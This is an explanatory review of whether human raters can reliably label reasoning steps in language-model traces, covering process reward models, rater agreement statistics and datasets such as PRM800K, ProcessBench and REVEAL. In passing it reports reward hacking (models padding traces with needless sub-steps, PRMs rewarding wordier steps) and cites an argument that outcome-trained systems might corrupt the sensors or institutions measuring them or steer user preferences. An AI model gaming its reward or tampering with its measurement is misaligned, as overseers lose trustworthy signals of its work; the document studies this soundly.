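# Can human raters reliably reward good reasoning rather than good-sounding conclusions?

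## How a judgement of reasoning becomes a reward

Large language models usually write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer a hard question. Developers improve the models partly by paying people, called raters, to judge the models' output. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second model called a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and developers then train the language model to produce output with high predicted ratings. Raters can judge the final answer, the trace, or both. Judging the trace is useful only if the ratings track the quality of the reasoning and not just how convincing the result sounds.

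A solution can reach the right answer through wrong reasoning even in primary-school arithmetic. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a problem in which Tyrion changes his face mask twice every time he goes out and goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use every two days? The model's first step correctly multiplies three outings by two masks to get six masks a day. The second step states that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", then multiplies six by two to get 12, the right answer. A wrong step in a solution whose final answer is right is called a trace error. Uesato and colleagues "lemon-picked" this example, meaning they chose it because it was bad, from a model they had trained on final answers alone.

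A generous reader could accept the reasoning in the mask problem as correct arithmetic, badly worded. Other trace errors are harder to excuse. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a solution that simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes. The result, 1/4, is correct, but the method would fail on almost any other fraction.

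The mask model is old now, but newer models make trace errors too. In *Right Is Not Enough*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected solutions to 146 competition problems from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained on outcomes. The answers were right in 80.1% of cases, but mathematics graduate students with competition experience judged the reasoning sound in only 39.7%, so about half of the right answers had a faulty argument behind them. Mang and colleagues tested stronger models on 32 problems, chosen because a small model had solved them only by unsound reasoning. They found trace errors in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5-thinking and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates apply to unusually treacherous problems, not to mathematics in general. In university-level analysis, *QEDBENCH* (2026) describes many proofs from frontier models as sound in structure with a few subtle, fatal gaps.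 Such errors are much harder to spot than two days in a day. All of these counts come from people reading traces, so they are accurate only if people can find the errors.

### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final answer, while process supervision gives feedback on the individual steps of the trace. Under outcome supervision, the mask solution earns full marks because the program checks only whether its final answer, 12, matches the correct answer, 12.

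Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) made the early argument for judging steps in *Supervise process, not outcomes*. They wrote it for Ought, the organisation then building the research assistant Elicit, and credited most of the ideas to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Their practical argument is that people can check today whether a forecaster's steps make sense, without waiting thirty years to grade a thirty-year forecast. Their safety argument is that a system trained hard enough on a measured outcome will eventually raise the measurement by whatever route is easiest, and corrupting the sensors or institutions that do the measuring may be easier than doing the job.

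In an example from Stuhlmüller and Byun, an outcome-based business adviser learns from returns, while a process-based one learns to imitate "actions that look good to a human supervisor in foresight". They object that outcome measures do not fully separate what seems good from what is good, but the same objection applies to a supervisor's approval, which is also a measurement. Their remedy is to divide a task into pieces so small that each makes sense by itself and a person can judge it. This helps only to the extent that people can judge the pieces.

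Uesato and colleagues add an argument that depends less on good raters. If a rater scores each action on its own merits, a model gains nothing from an action that would sway the rater's later scores. A model trained on overall user satisfaction could gain by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They offer this as reasoning about future systems, since it can't be tested on maths word problems.

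### From one trace to a reward

The mask solution has two steps and a final answer, each on its own line. In the procedure of Uesato and colleagues, a rater sees the problem, a reference solution and the model's trace, and marks the first major mistake. A major mistake is a step that gives incorrect information, or one that would have to be undone to reach the correct solution. The second line meets only the first criterion, because it is false but doesn't have to be undone to reach 12.

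The rater's single mark then determines the step label for every line. Lines before the mark count as correct, and the marked line and all later lines count as incorrect. The three lines of the mask trace are therefore labelled correct, incorrect, incorrect, even though the 12 in the last line is the right number. Outcome labels for these lines would be correct, correct, correct.

Step labelling commonly stops at the first mistake. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains that correctness can become ambiguous after that point, since a later step may follow logically from a false one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), the OpenAI study that produced the large PRM800K set of step labels, also stops there, partly to limit the cost of labelling. Without an answer to check against, a rater already has to look for the first mistake to decide whether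 a solution is correct.

Raters cannot read every trace that a model will ever write, so their labels go into training a process reward model (PRM), a reward model that scores each step. It is itself a language model. After each step it computes one number for a "correct" token and another for an "incorrect" token, l₊ and l₋, and Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *CoLD*, write the step's score as

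r = exp(l₊) / (exp(l₊) + exp(l₋))

A process reward model (PRM) gives each reasoning step a score between 0 and 1. Training pushes the score towards 1 on steps labelled "correct" and towards 0 on the others, so the score estimates a rater's verdict. If raters regularly accept a certain kind of mistake, a PRM that predicts their verdicts well will give steps with that mistake high scores.

The name "PRM" causes some confusion because some developers use it for models that estimate the chance that a partial solution will reach the right answer. These models score each step, as in process supervision, but the scores are closer to outcome supervision because they depend on the likely final answer. Such a model could reasonably give the garbled mask line a high score, since the solution is still likely to reach 12.

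Developers then use the scores for selection or for training. In selection, also called best-of-N, the model writes many solutions to one problem and the one the PRM scores highest becomes the output. Lightman and colleagues used their PRM only for selection, choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. For training, Uesato and colleagues had the model generate 96 candidates for the next step, kept the one with the highest PRM score, and repeated this until the model reached an answer or 15 steps. They then fine-tuned the model on the resulting traces.

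When the PRM is used for selection, a flaw in it results in one bad pick but doesn't change the model that wrote the candidates. In training, the model learns to produce whatever the flaw rewards.

Training on steps also requires rewarding each step according to its own score. According to *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), existing methods that reward a model for meeting a written list of criteria add the scores into one number for the whole trace. Good steps in failed solutions then lose reward and bad steps in successful ones gain it, which brings back part of the problem that process supervision was meant to solve.

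### From step scores to one score

Choosing between whole solutions requires a rule for combining the step scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply them and interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. For a four-step solution with scores of 0.99, 0.97, 0.60 and 0.98, the product is 0.56. The main alternative, the minimum rule, uses the lowest step score, which is 0.60 here. The table adds three more rules and two solutions in which every step scores 0.97.

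| Rule | Four steps: 0.99, 0.97, 0.60, 0.98 | Five steps at 0.97 | Twenty steps at 0.97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Geometric mean | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Last step only | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions. Twenty steps at 0.97 give a product of 0.54, which is lower than the score of the short solution with one doubtful step. This is reasonable if each step has an independent 3% risk of error, because a chain of twenty then has a 46% chance of containing at least one error. But the number of steps also depends on where the model breaks its lines, so the same argument can score lower in twenty short lines than in five long ones. And if a PRM scores every step slightly too low, the error compounds with each step and long solutions are marked down the most.

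The last-step rule has the opposite weakness, since in the table it ranks the doubtful solution first. It makes more sense with labels like those of Uesato and colleagues, where "correct" means every step so far is correct, so the final score covers the whole trace.

How step scores are combined seems to make little difference to final-answer accuracy. Lightman and colleagues got 78.2% of problems right with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, and noted that the product is slightly biased against longer solutions. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum because one error invalidates a proof, although the plain average did slightly better in its tests.

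The choice of rule affects which reasoning gets picked more than how many final answers are right. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, used the product and the geometric mean of the same step scores to pick from 32 candidate solutions to each of 500 competition problems. With a PRM from the Qwen family, the two rules picked different solutions on 216 problems, but their totals of right answers were 372 and 369. Zheng also deleted single steps from candidate solutions, using seven scoring models and two sets of problems. In all 14 combinations, the deletion changed the pick more often under the product than under the geometric mean, by about 10 percentage points on average, though the gap was small for the Qwen model. These results don't establish which rule picks the better argument, but they show that comparing final answers can miss a large difference in which reasoning gets rewarded.

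Although having more steps can lower a solution's score, having longer steps can raise it. Zheng and colleagues rewrote steps to be wordier without changing their content, and the PRM scored the wordier versions higher.

### Agreement between raters, and what it leaves out

All of this depends on the first verdict, the rater's mark on the trace. Reliability is how consistently different raters, or one rater on different days, give the same verdict. Validity is how well the verdict measures what it is supposed to measure. *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, 2026) illustrates the difference with an essay marker that measures only length. Its marks would be perfectly reliable but would have almost no validity as a measure of writing quality.

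Something similar has happened with real AI markers. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* reports that AI marks depended too much on essay length and range of vocabulary, and too little on the quality of academic reasoning. A fuller Cambridge report adds that the systems nevertheless agreed with one another better than with human markers. Human raters can also share a blind spot. Two people who know that the answer is 12 may both skim the line that leads to it.

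Reliability is at least easy to measure. Suppose two raters read the same 200 traces, all with right answers, and either accept each trace or flag it as containing a mistake.

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B flags |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A accepts** | 165 | 13 |
| **Rater A flags** | 13 | 9 |

They give the same verdict on 174 traces, or 87%. Much of that would happen anyway. Each rater accepts 89% of the traces and flags 11%, so two people handing out verdicts at those rates without reading a word would agree on 0.89 × 0.89 + 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.804 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With A for the observed agreement and C for the agreement expected by chance,

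κ = (A − C) / (1 − C) = (0.87 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.34

where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The table is invented, but it reproduces the 87% and the 0.34 that Uesato and colleagues reported for their own raters on whole traces with right answers. A rater who accepted everything unread would match rater A on 89% of the traces, which is better than rater B manages, and would have a kappa of 0.

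Kappa tends to be low when one of the verdicts is rare, so 0.34 does not prove that the raters were careless. Still, the rare verdict, that a trace is faulty, is the one process supervision is meant to provide. At least one rater flagged 35 of the traces, and both flagged 9 of those. The share of traces counted as faulty is therefore 17.5% if one flag is enough and 4.5% if two are needed.

Krippendorff's alpha, the other common measure, compares observed with expected disagreement, and it can handle any number of raters, missing verdicts and graded scales.

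Neither measure shows whether the raters were right. If every trace is either sound or unsound, each disagreement contains one wrong verdict, so these two raters made at least 26 mistakes in their 400 verdicts. The table doesn't rule out many more, since dozens of the 165 traces that both accepted could be unsound and kappa would be the same.

Human raters can reliably reward good reasoning only if three conditions hold. First, someone must be able to state the criterion well enough to settle cases like the mask problem, where one reader sees false reasoning and another sees clumsy wording. Second, raters must apply that criterion even when the answer looks right and the mistake is an unstated condition deep in a proof. Third, a high score must still mean good reasoning after a model has trained to get high scores. This third condition can fail even when the verdicts on single steps are sound.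 In one experiment in *ScalePRM* (2025), the reward included the average correctness of the steps, and the models learned to split simple operations into needless sub-steps.

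## Step labels in mathematics and how far raters agree on them

Mathematics should be the easiest subject in which to label steps, because a rater can often check whether a step is valid. Raters agree well when the final answer is wrong, which guarantees that there is a mistake to find. They agree much less when the final answer is right, and outcome supervision cannot distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning in those solutions.

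Most of the evidence comes from three datasets published between 2022 and 2024. The models they used are long out of date, but the studies also measured the people doing the labelling, and those results are more useful today. Two datasets from 2025 cover longer traces and harder proofs from stronger models.

### Primary-school problems

Uesato and colleagues took their problems from GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems. Raters had a reference solution, so they didn't have to solve the problems themselves, yet only 21 of 91 applicants passed the entrance test. The test used four solutions on which three of the researchers agreed about the first major mistake, and applicants had to mark at least three of the four correctly.

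The researchers then gave a fifth of the training problems to two raters each. Four of the 21 raters agreed with their partners less than 75% of the time. When the researchers read the disputed solutions, they found that these four raters had usually made the error, so they threw out all of the four raters' ratings, about 21% of the data. That left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

After this clean-up, two raters picked the same first wrong step 92% of the time, with a kappa of 0.915. This agreement is inflated because the researchers measured it on the same problems they had used to decide which raters to remove. They expect the effect to be small, since most raters' agreement with their partners was either clearly high or clearly low.

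The 87% agreement and the kappa of 0.34 come from the evaluation, in which raters saw only traces with right answers and judged each trace as a whole. Uesato and colleagues explain the drop by saying that a solution with a wrong answer often has one fairly clear-cut bad step, while in a solution with a right answer it can be hard to tell whether any step is wrong.

The two kappas overstate the contrast. Raw agreement fell by only five points, but kappa corrects for chance agreement, which differs greatly between the two tasks. Raters locating a mistake choose among many steps, so two people marking steps at random would rarely choose the same one. An agreement of 92% with a kappa of 0.915 implies chance agreement of about 6% on that task, compared with about 80% for the yes-or-no verdict on right-answer traces.

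The explanation still holds. Two raters who mark the same first wrong step also agree on whether the trace is sound, so agreement on that simpler question must have been at least 92% on the training problems. The researchers chose those problems because the model's most common answer to them was wrong. For traces with right answers, agreement on soundness was 87%.

The flagged traces vary a lot. Uesato and colleagues print five random examples from a model trained on final answers. In one, Sam wants to sell 120 crates of bread in a week and sells 20, 15, 12 and 18. The model adds these up to 55 instead of 65 and subtracts 55 from 120, which leaves 65. It then mistakes this 65 for the number of crates sold and subtracts it from 120, which gives the correct shortfall of 55. Few people would defend this reasoning, since the answer is right only because the two mistakes cancel out.

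In another example, about two people catching sea creatures, all the sums are correct, but the rater flagged an empty line before the final answer. The researchers think the trace should have passed. Five examples are too few to estimate how often raters raise such false alarms, but even a low rate matters once real errors become rare.

### When errors are rarer than disagreements

For each of ten model versions, two raters judged about 200 traces with right answers. Uesato and colleagues report the average of the two raters' flag rates, and a range from the share of traces both raters flagged to the share at least one flagged. The table shows six of the versions. Its last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of one rater's flags that the other also raised.

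| Training, and how the final output was chosen | Average trace error | Both flagged | At least one flagged | Flags shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers; majority vote | 19.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% | 40% |
| Human-written solutions; majority vote | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% | 42% |
| Human-written solutions; outcome-trained reward model | 4.4% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 14% |
| Human-written solutions; PRM | 3.5% | 0.5% | 6.5% | 14% |
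| Human-written solutions, then PRM rewards; PRM | 3.8% | 0.5% | 7.1% | 13% |
| Human-written solutions, then outcome-trained rewards; outcome-trained reward model | 3.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 0% |

The last row is the study's best result, a trace error of 3.4%. The two raters never flagged the same trace from that model. On about 14 of the 200 traces, one rater raised a flag and the other did not. The raters agreed on 93% of the traces, but if each raised half of the flags, their kappa was slightly below zero.

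This pattern would arise if the model made no trace errors and each rater raised a false alarm on about one trace in thirty, but also if the model made 14 subtle errors and one rater missed each of them. The labels don't show which happened. Over all ten versions, the second rater agreed with only about 30% of the first rater's flags.

Large differences between models remain clear despite this uncertainty. The version trained only on final answers has a trace error of at least 7.9%, which is above the highest estimate for the best version, 6.8%. But the four lowest averages are too uncertain to rank, which weakens the study as evidence for human step labels. The model that scored 3.4% first imitated human-written solutions and then trained against a reward model that had learned from final answers alone. The versions that used human step labels scored 3.5% and 3.8%.

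People still shaped the winning model by writing the solutions it imitated, but labelling its steps brought no measurable further gain. One reason may be that the reward model trained on final answers had learned to judge steps anyway. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step was easier for the model than working out the answer, and they warn that this may not hold in other subjects.

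### PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, from the competition collection MATH, and worked on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Raters labelled each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were ambiguous or made no progress.

Raters saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. The researchers left the solution out so that raters wouldn't favour one route to the answer, and included the answer because it can help raters clear up their own misunderstandings. Seeing the answer also let raters know in advance which solutions had failed.

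Raters in the main phase of the project, which supplied about 95% of the labels, first had to label 30 test solutions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers mixed another 10 to 20 test problems into each of ten rounds of labelling and removed raters whose quality slipped too far. These checks compare raters with the researchers and not with one another, so they come closer to measuring validity than reliability, if the researchers' labels were right. The pass mark was lenient, since a rater could disagree with the researchers on a quarter of the test and still get in.

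Negative labels also cover more than false steps. A step could avoid one only if it was correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and any computation in it was easy to verify. A true statement that rested on a page of unexplained algebra could therefore get the same label as a false one. These criteria make sense if the aim is to train models to write checkable solutions, but a PRM trained on these labels learns to predict whether a step meets all of the criteria, not just whether it is correct.

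The bigger limitation is the choice of solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately showed raters solutions that their current PRM rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. The PRM had to be mistaken about at least one step in each, so a human label was likely to be useful for training. As a result, only 14.2% of the solutions in the dataset reach the correct answer.

The raters thus spent most of their time on solutions they knew contained a mistake. In the earlier study, the 92% agreement came from such problems, while the kappa of 0.34 came from traces with right answers. Despite its size, PRM800K contains comparatively little information about how well people find errors in such traces.

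Lightman and colleagues used step labels to train a useful reward model. Using it to select solutions, they solved 78.2% of test problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome-trained reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer, all from the same pool of solutions. On questions from recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions per question, the figures were 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%.

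The outcome-trained reward model learned from about ten times as many solutions as the PRM, and they were drawn at random, while the PRM learned from the hand-picked failures. The gap between the two models could come from the step labels, the selection of solutions or both. The score also depended only on final answers.

To get a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions and used the large PRM in place of human raters. Step labels beat outcome labels at every amount of data they tried. This is good evidence that a label on each step is more informative than one label per solution. It is only weak evidence about human raters, because a single model supplied the labels and tired people would have been less consistent.

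The scaling results may also explain why the two studies differ. With few step labels and many outcome labels, the methods do about equally well, which fits what Uesato and colleagues found with 1,560 solutions. The advantage of step labels appears at larger scale. If this explanation is right, noisy human labels can still be worth collecting in large numbers, at least when the goal is more right answers.

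### From primary school to the olympiad

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence on how difficulty affects raters. It contains 3,400 solutions for testing whether models can find the earliest mistake. Twelve open models from the Qwen and LLaMA families generated the solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Half of the solutions for each of the four collections had right answers.

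The raters had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam and a tutorial. They only had to find errors, not solve the problems, but they reported hesitating when they were unsure of the right approach, which slowed them down and made their labels worse. Zheng and colleagues then gave them reference solutions and told them to keep checking the model's solution step by step. If doctoral-level raters need that help with olympiad problems, unaided raters with less training are unlikely to label the solutions reliably.

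Three raters judged each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same verdict. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers dropped the solution. In the table, "flawed" and "sound" refer to this final verdict, regardless of the solution's answer.

| Problems | First three agreed, flawed solutions | First three agreed, sound solutions | Right answers with a trace error | Flawed solutions with a right answer |
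|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% | 3% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% | 16% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% | 24% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% | 34% |

Agreement falls steadily with difficulty for both flawed and sound solutions. It's lower for flawed solutions partly because raters have to name the same step, while for a sound solution they only have to agree that there is no mistake. A split on a flawed solution may mean that one rater missed the mistake, or that all three found a mistake but placed it at different steps. A split on a sound solution is easier to interpret, because it means that at least one of the first three raters flagged a step when the eventual majority found nothing wrong. This happened with about one in five sound solutions on Omni-MATH.

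From the top of the table to the bottom, the mathematics gets harder, the average flawed solution lengthens from 5.3 steps to 8.6, and trace errors rise from 3% to 34% of flawed solutions (last column, calculated from the counts in *ProcessBench*). Agreement falls from 66.7% to 47.8%, which is consistent with trace errors being harder to agree on. But the difficulty of the problems could also explain the fall, so it does not measure the effect of trace errors alone.

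These percentages also leave out the most disputed solutions. The researchers dropped about 30% of the solutions they sent to raters, nearly always because no three of the five raters gave the same verdict. With those solutions included, the first three raters agreed on only about 46%, compared with 66% of the solutions that were kept. The labels in the finished dataset are probably good, since three experts agreed on each one, but a typical expert's verdict on a typical solution is less reliable than the dataset suggests.

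Dropping disputed solutions affects the trace-error rates too. The rise from 3.5% to 51.8% covers only solutions on which three experts could agree. The dropped solutions might contain a disproportionate number of subtle mistakes, or they might be mostly sound solutions that drew minor objections. Dropping them is unlikely, by itself, to explain a rise this steep. Zheng and colleagues found higher rates on harder problems for all the models they used, so the rise doesn't come from a single error-prone model. The exact figures are still specific to 2024 models and to how the researchers sampled them.

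Errors that raters miss are harder to catch when the final answer is right. In fewer than 1% of cases, the raters settled on "no error" for a solution whose final answer was wrong. Assuming the reference answer was right, the raters had missed an error, and the researchers could remove these solutions because the answers didn't match. But if three raters overlook the same gap in a proof that reaches the correct result, this check can't catch it, and the solution enters the dataset as sound.

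*ProcessBench* also gives some independent support to the PRM800K labels. Zheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and compared it with open PRMs whose developers had mostly generated step labels automatically. The PRM trained on human labels was better at finding the mistakes that the *ProcessBench* raters had marked. The PRM800K labels, despite any noise in them, therefore helped a model match other raters' judgements on other problems.

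### Long traces and full proofs

Reasoning models now write traces thousands of words long, so labelling every line is hardly practical. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, introduced DeltaBench, a set of 1,236 long traces from DeepSeek-R1 and two other reasoning models. The traces cover mathematics (562 of them), programming, science and general reasoning. They average about 4,400 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

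He and colleagues had GPT-4 group the lines of each trace into sections, with one sub-task per section and about 16 sections per trace. Raters with master's or doctoral degrees then decided whether each section contained an error. If it did, they noted the first wrong step, explained the error and wrote a correction. They also judged whether the section was useful and whether any reflection, meaning a passage where the model rechecks its own work, was correct.

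Sections are easier for people to follow than hundreds of tiny steps, but they make the labels depend on how a language model divided the text. Stopping at the first mistake also works less well on long traces. A model may try a bad approach, notice the problem and start again, so its first mistake may have little to do with the argument it finally relies on. DeltaBench raters therefore labelled every section. They found 27% of the sections redundant and about 68% of the reflections useless, so a long trace can contain much text that is neither wrong nor part of the argument.

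For DeltaBench, three raters and two reviewers worked on each trace, and five more people made spot checks, at about $15 per trace. Some parts of the dataset went to more than one group of raters, and the researchers sent work back for revision when the groups' labels were too inconsistent. But automatic checks had already selected the traces as likely to be wrong, so DeltaBench, like PRM800K, mostly tests whether people can locate an error they have good reason to expect.

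In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) chose a setting where the final answer helps raters much less. They collected 80 recent olympiad problems and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. The final set has 200 solutions with 1,860 steps in total. In 78.5% of cases the task is open-ended, typically a proof, so raters can't just compare a final number with the correct one.

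To count as correct, a step had to be valid and sufficiently justified. If it used a theorem, the rater had to confirm that the theorem's conditions held. When a solution claimed that a second case "follows by a similar argument", the rater had to check that it did. Any step that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong, so after the false step 1 + 1 = 3, adding 5 to get 8 would be wrong even though 3 + 5 = 8.

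42% of the steps were wrong by this standard, although many may only have inherited an earlier mistake. The standard also makes agreement between raters look higher when it is counted by step than it is on their independent judgements. If two raters agree that step 3 is wrong and every later step depends on it, they will automatically agree that the later steps are wrong too.

Some flaws in a proof aren't in any particular step. If a proof omits a necessary case, none of its written steps is false. Raters' instructions were to mark the last step then, because it states a conclusion that the proof hasn't established. This convention is sensible, but raters who hadn't read it could agree about the flaw and still label different steps.

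To find these errors, Pandit and colleagues used 52 raters, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. Each solution went through one round of labelling and three rounds of review. Labelling took 90 minutes on average and review took 63, and a single solution took up to four hours. Raters could use mathematical software, the internet and language models, so the labels are not purely human judgements.

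The 63 minutes probably covers all three rounds of review, or about 20 minutes a round, since the total was just over 500 hours. In 20 minutes a reviewer can check the reasons for a verdict but can hardly repeat an hour and a half of work, so the review is probably better at catching false alarms, which come with a stated reason, than errors the first rater never noticed.

Work by human students gives a rough comparison. For *MathEDU* (Hsu, Tang and Yen, 2025), three experts in mathematics education marked 4,048 written solutions by six university students. In one problem, a faster train overtakes a slower train of the same length, and the student finds the combined length but forgets to halve it. The experts decided which of five kinds of error each solution contained, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78.

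That is much higher than the 0.34 for model traces with right answers, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Hsu and colleagues measured agreement on the type of error, not its location, and counted 998 of the student solutions as incorrect. Still, their result suggests that experts can agree well about mistakes in ordinary mathematics when the mistakes have visible consequences.

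### How far to trust a label on a right answer

The most direct measurement of rater agreement on solutions with right answers is still the kappa of 0.34 from Uesato and colleagues. The conditions were favourable, with primary-school arithmetic, short traces, screened raters and a reference solution to compare with. The *ProcessBench* raters were far better qualified but still often disagreed on harder problems. A single rater's flag should therefore count as a reason to look again, not as proof of an error, unless the answer reveals the mistake. A single rater's pass on a long proof deserves even less trust, because raters have no natural point at which to stop looking for a mistake that may not exist.

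Several qualified raters with enough time can produce much better labels, though mainly for solutions on which they can agree. The time required then becomes the obstacle. Labelling and reviewing one *Hard2Verify* solution took about two and a half hours. At that rate, a dataset with as many solutions as PRM800K would take about 190,000 hours, or nearly a hundred people working full-time for a year. Relabelling PRM800K itself would take far less time, because most MATH solutions are much quicker to check than an olympiad proof. But a PRM meant to judge olympiad proofs would need labels on such proofs.

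## Step labels outside mathematics

A language model was asked whether a black widow would have use for peaches. It reasoned that a black widow is a spider, that peaches are a fruit, that a black widow would thus have use for peaches, and that the answer is yes. The first two steps are true, but the third doesn't follow from them. Most people would reject this argument, yet they could still disagree about how to label the second step, which is true but doesn't support the conclusion, and the fourth, which follows from the faulty third step. A rater can often check a step in mathematics by redoing it, but the labels here depend on what the raters have agreed to count as a mistake.

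The example comes from *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024), which introduced REVEAL, a dataset of step labels on answers to general-knowledge questions. The models that wrote the answers are long out of date, but the paper documents in unusual detail how people disagree about ordinary reasoning.

An earlier paper, *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022), lists nine types of error: bad grammar, facts that don't match the problem, invented information, redundancy, repetition, missing steps, incoherence, lack of common sense and wrong arithmetic. Expert raters applied the list to model output, mainly to test automatic scores. In one problem, Shelley is visiting "that city with that famous market where they throw the fish", and the question is whether she will be near the Pacific. The model wrote that the market could be anywhere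 in the world, although many readers would recognise Seattle. Two raters could both see this flaw, but one might label it a lack of common sense and the other a missing step. Jacovi and colleagues cite this work as evidence that agreement on step labels is hard to reach and expensive.

### Four questions about each step

REVEAL raters didn't have to choose from a long list of errors. They answered up to four questions about each step:

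1. Is the step relevant to the question?
2. Does it state a fact that needs an outside source, draw an inference from earlier steps, or both?
3. If it states a fact, does a given Wikipedia paragraph support it fully, support it partly, contradict it or do neither?
4. If it draws an inference, does the inference follow from the question and the earlier steps?

An irrelevant step doesn't count against the answer, and an inference that comes after a faulty one gets no logic label. In the spider answer, the third step is therefore wrong and the fourth has no logic label.

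Jacovi and colleagues made fact-checking and logic separate tasks because they need different kinds of attention. A rater checking a fact reads one paragraph closely and ignores everything else, while a rater checking an inference has to keep the whole answer in mind and notice what is missing. The researchers argue that the two tasks interfere with each other and are easier to do one at a time. Separating them also allowed different people to do each task, and after the pilot rounds some raters did only one.

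In the logic task, raters assume that every stated fact is true. One answer gives Texas 39.53 million people and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has the bigger population. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from the two figures, so the inference counts as correct. Without this rule, a rater who knows that California is bigger might mark down a valid inference because its conclusion is false.

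Five raters from a pool of 13 labelled each answer in each task and wrote a reason for every label. Each rater needed five to ten minutes per step, so the five together spent 100 to 200 minutes on a four-step answer. Even so, Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic, which means the raters disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance.

The researchers then set aside 18% of the answers as indecisive, because each had at least one step on which no three of the five raters gave the same label. This test is lenient for inferences, because raters can only label them correct or incorrect, so five verdicts always produce a majority. An inference could presumably fail only if some raters gave no verdict, for example because they treated the step as a statement of fact. This may explain why about 3% of the logic steps failed, compared with 8% of the factual ones.

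Agreement on the factual labels is also weak evidence of whether a step is true. Raters found 38.6% of the factual steps unsupported by the paragraphs they saw. When Jacovi and colleagues checked 40 of these steps, 19 were false and 21 were true. One of the true steps was that hitting the back of the rim is common in basketball, which no retrieved paragraph mentioned. A model rewarded for supported steps would lose reward for such a statement even if all five raters agreed on the label.

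### What the raters disagreed about

Jacovi and colleagues read all the disputed steps and the raters' written reasons, and sorted the likely causes of disagreement into 13 kinds. The table shows how often each kind occurred among the 199 disputed factual steps and the 52 disputed logic steps. One step could have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | Facts | Logic | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
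| World knowledge | 26% | 15% | Whether a rater may assume that a civil war takes place within one country |
| Boundary between labels | 24% | – | A source confirms that someone is a singer but not the stated birth year: partly supported or unsupported? (invented) |
| Missing "about" or "roughly" | 13% | – | A step gives a city exactly 8 million people and the source says 8.3 million (invented) |
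| Specialist knowledge | 13% | 8% | The rules of a sport, which some raters treat as common knowledge |
| Unclear reference | 13% | 31% | "Westworld" could be the film or the television series |
| Averages and ranges | 10% | – | A step says a cat weighs 4 kg and the source says 3 to 6 kg (invented) |
| Different time frames | 10% | 2% | "Maradona is a soccer player", when the source calls him a former player |
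| Display problem | 3% | – | The rater's screen cuts off the end of a claim (invented) |
| Acceptable rounding | 2% | – | "Around 7.5 billion people", when the source says 7.55 billion |
| Inference within the source | 2% | – | A source distinguishes mammals from birds without saying that they are different classes |
| Faulty earlier inference | 1% | 29% | The "yes" in the spider answer, which follows from a bad step |
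| Calculation or units | – | 42% | Converting a volume from gallons to cubic metres (invented) |
| Disputed relevance | – | 23% | The remark that peaches are a fruit (invented) |

In many of these disagreements, neither rater overlooked anything. A rater who accepts common knowledge and one who wants a source for everything can work carefully and still give different labels. Jacovi and colleagues think that clearer instructions would help with world knowledge and with the boundaries between labels, and that raters who know the subject would help with specialist questions. Calculations have a right answer, but they were still the most common source of trouble in the logic task, so some of the low agreement comes from steps that were hard to check.

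### Correct steps and useful steps

Many datasets also use step labels to record whether a step was worth taking. This is harder to judge than correctness, because a true statement can be more or less useful. In *DDX-TRACE* (2026), raters labelled each diagnostic step in a set of medical cases as essential, optional or unnecessary. They agreed on 75.2% of the steps, with a kappa of 0.36. Most disagreements were between essential and optional, where competent doctors might reasonably differ.

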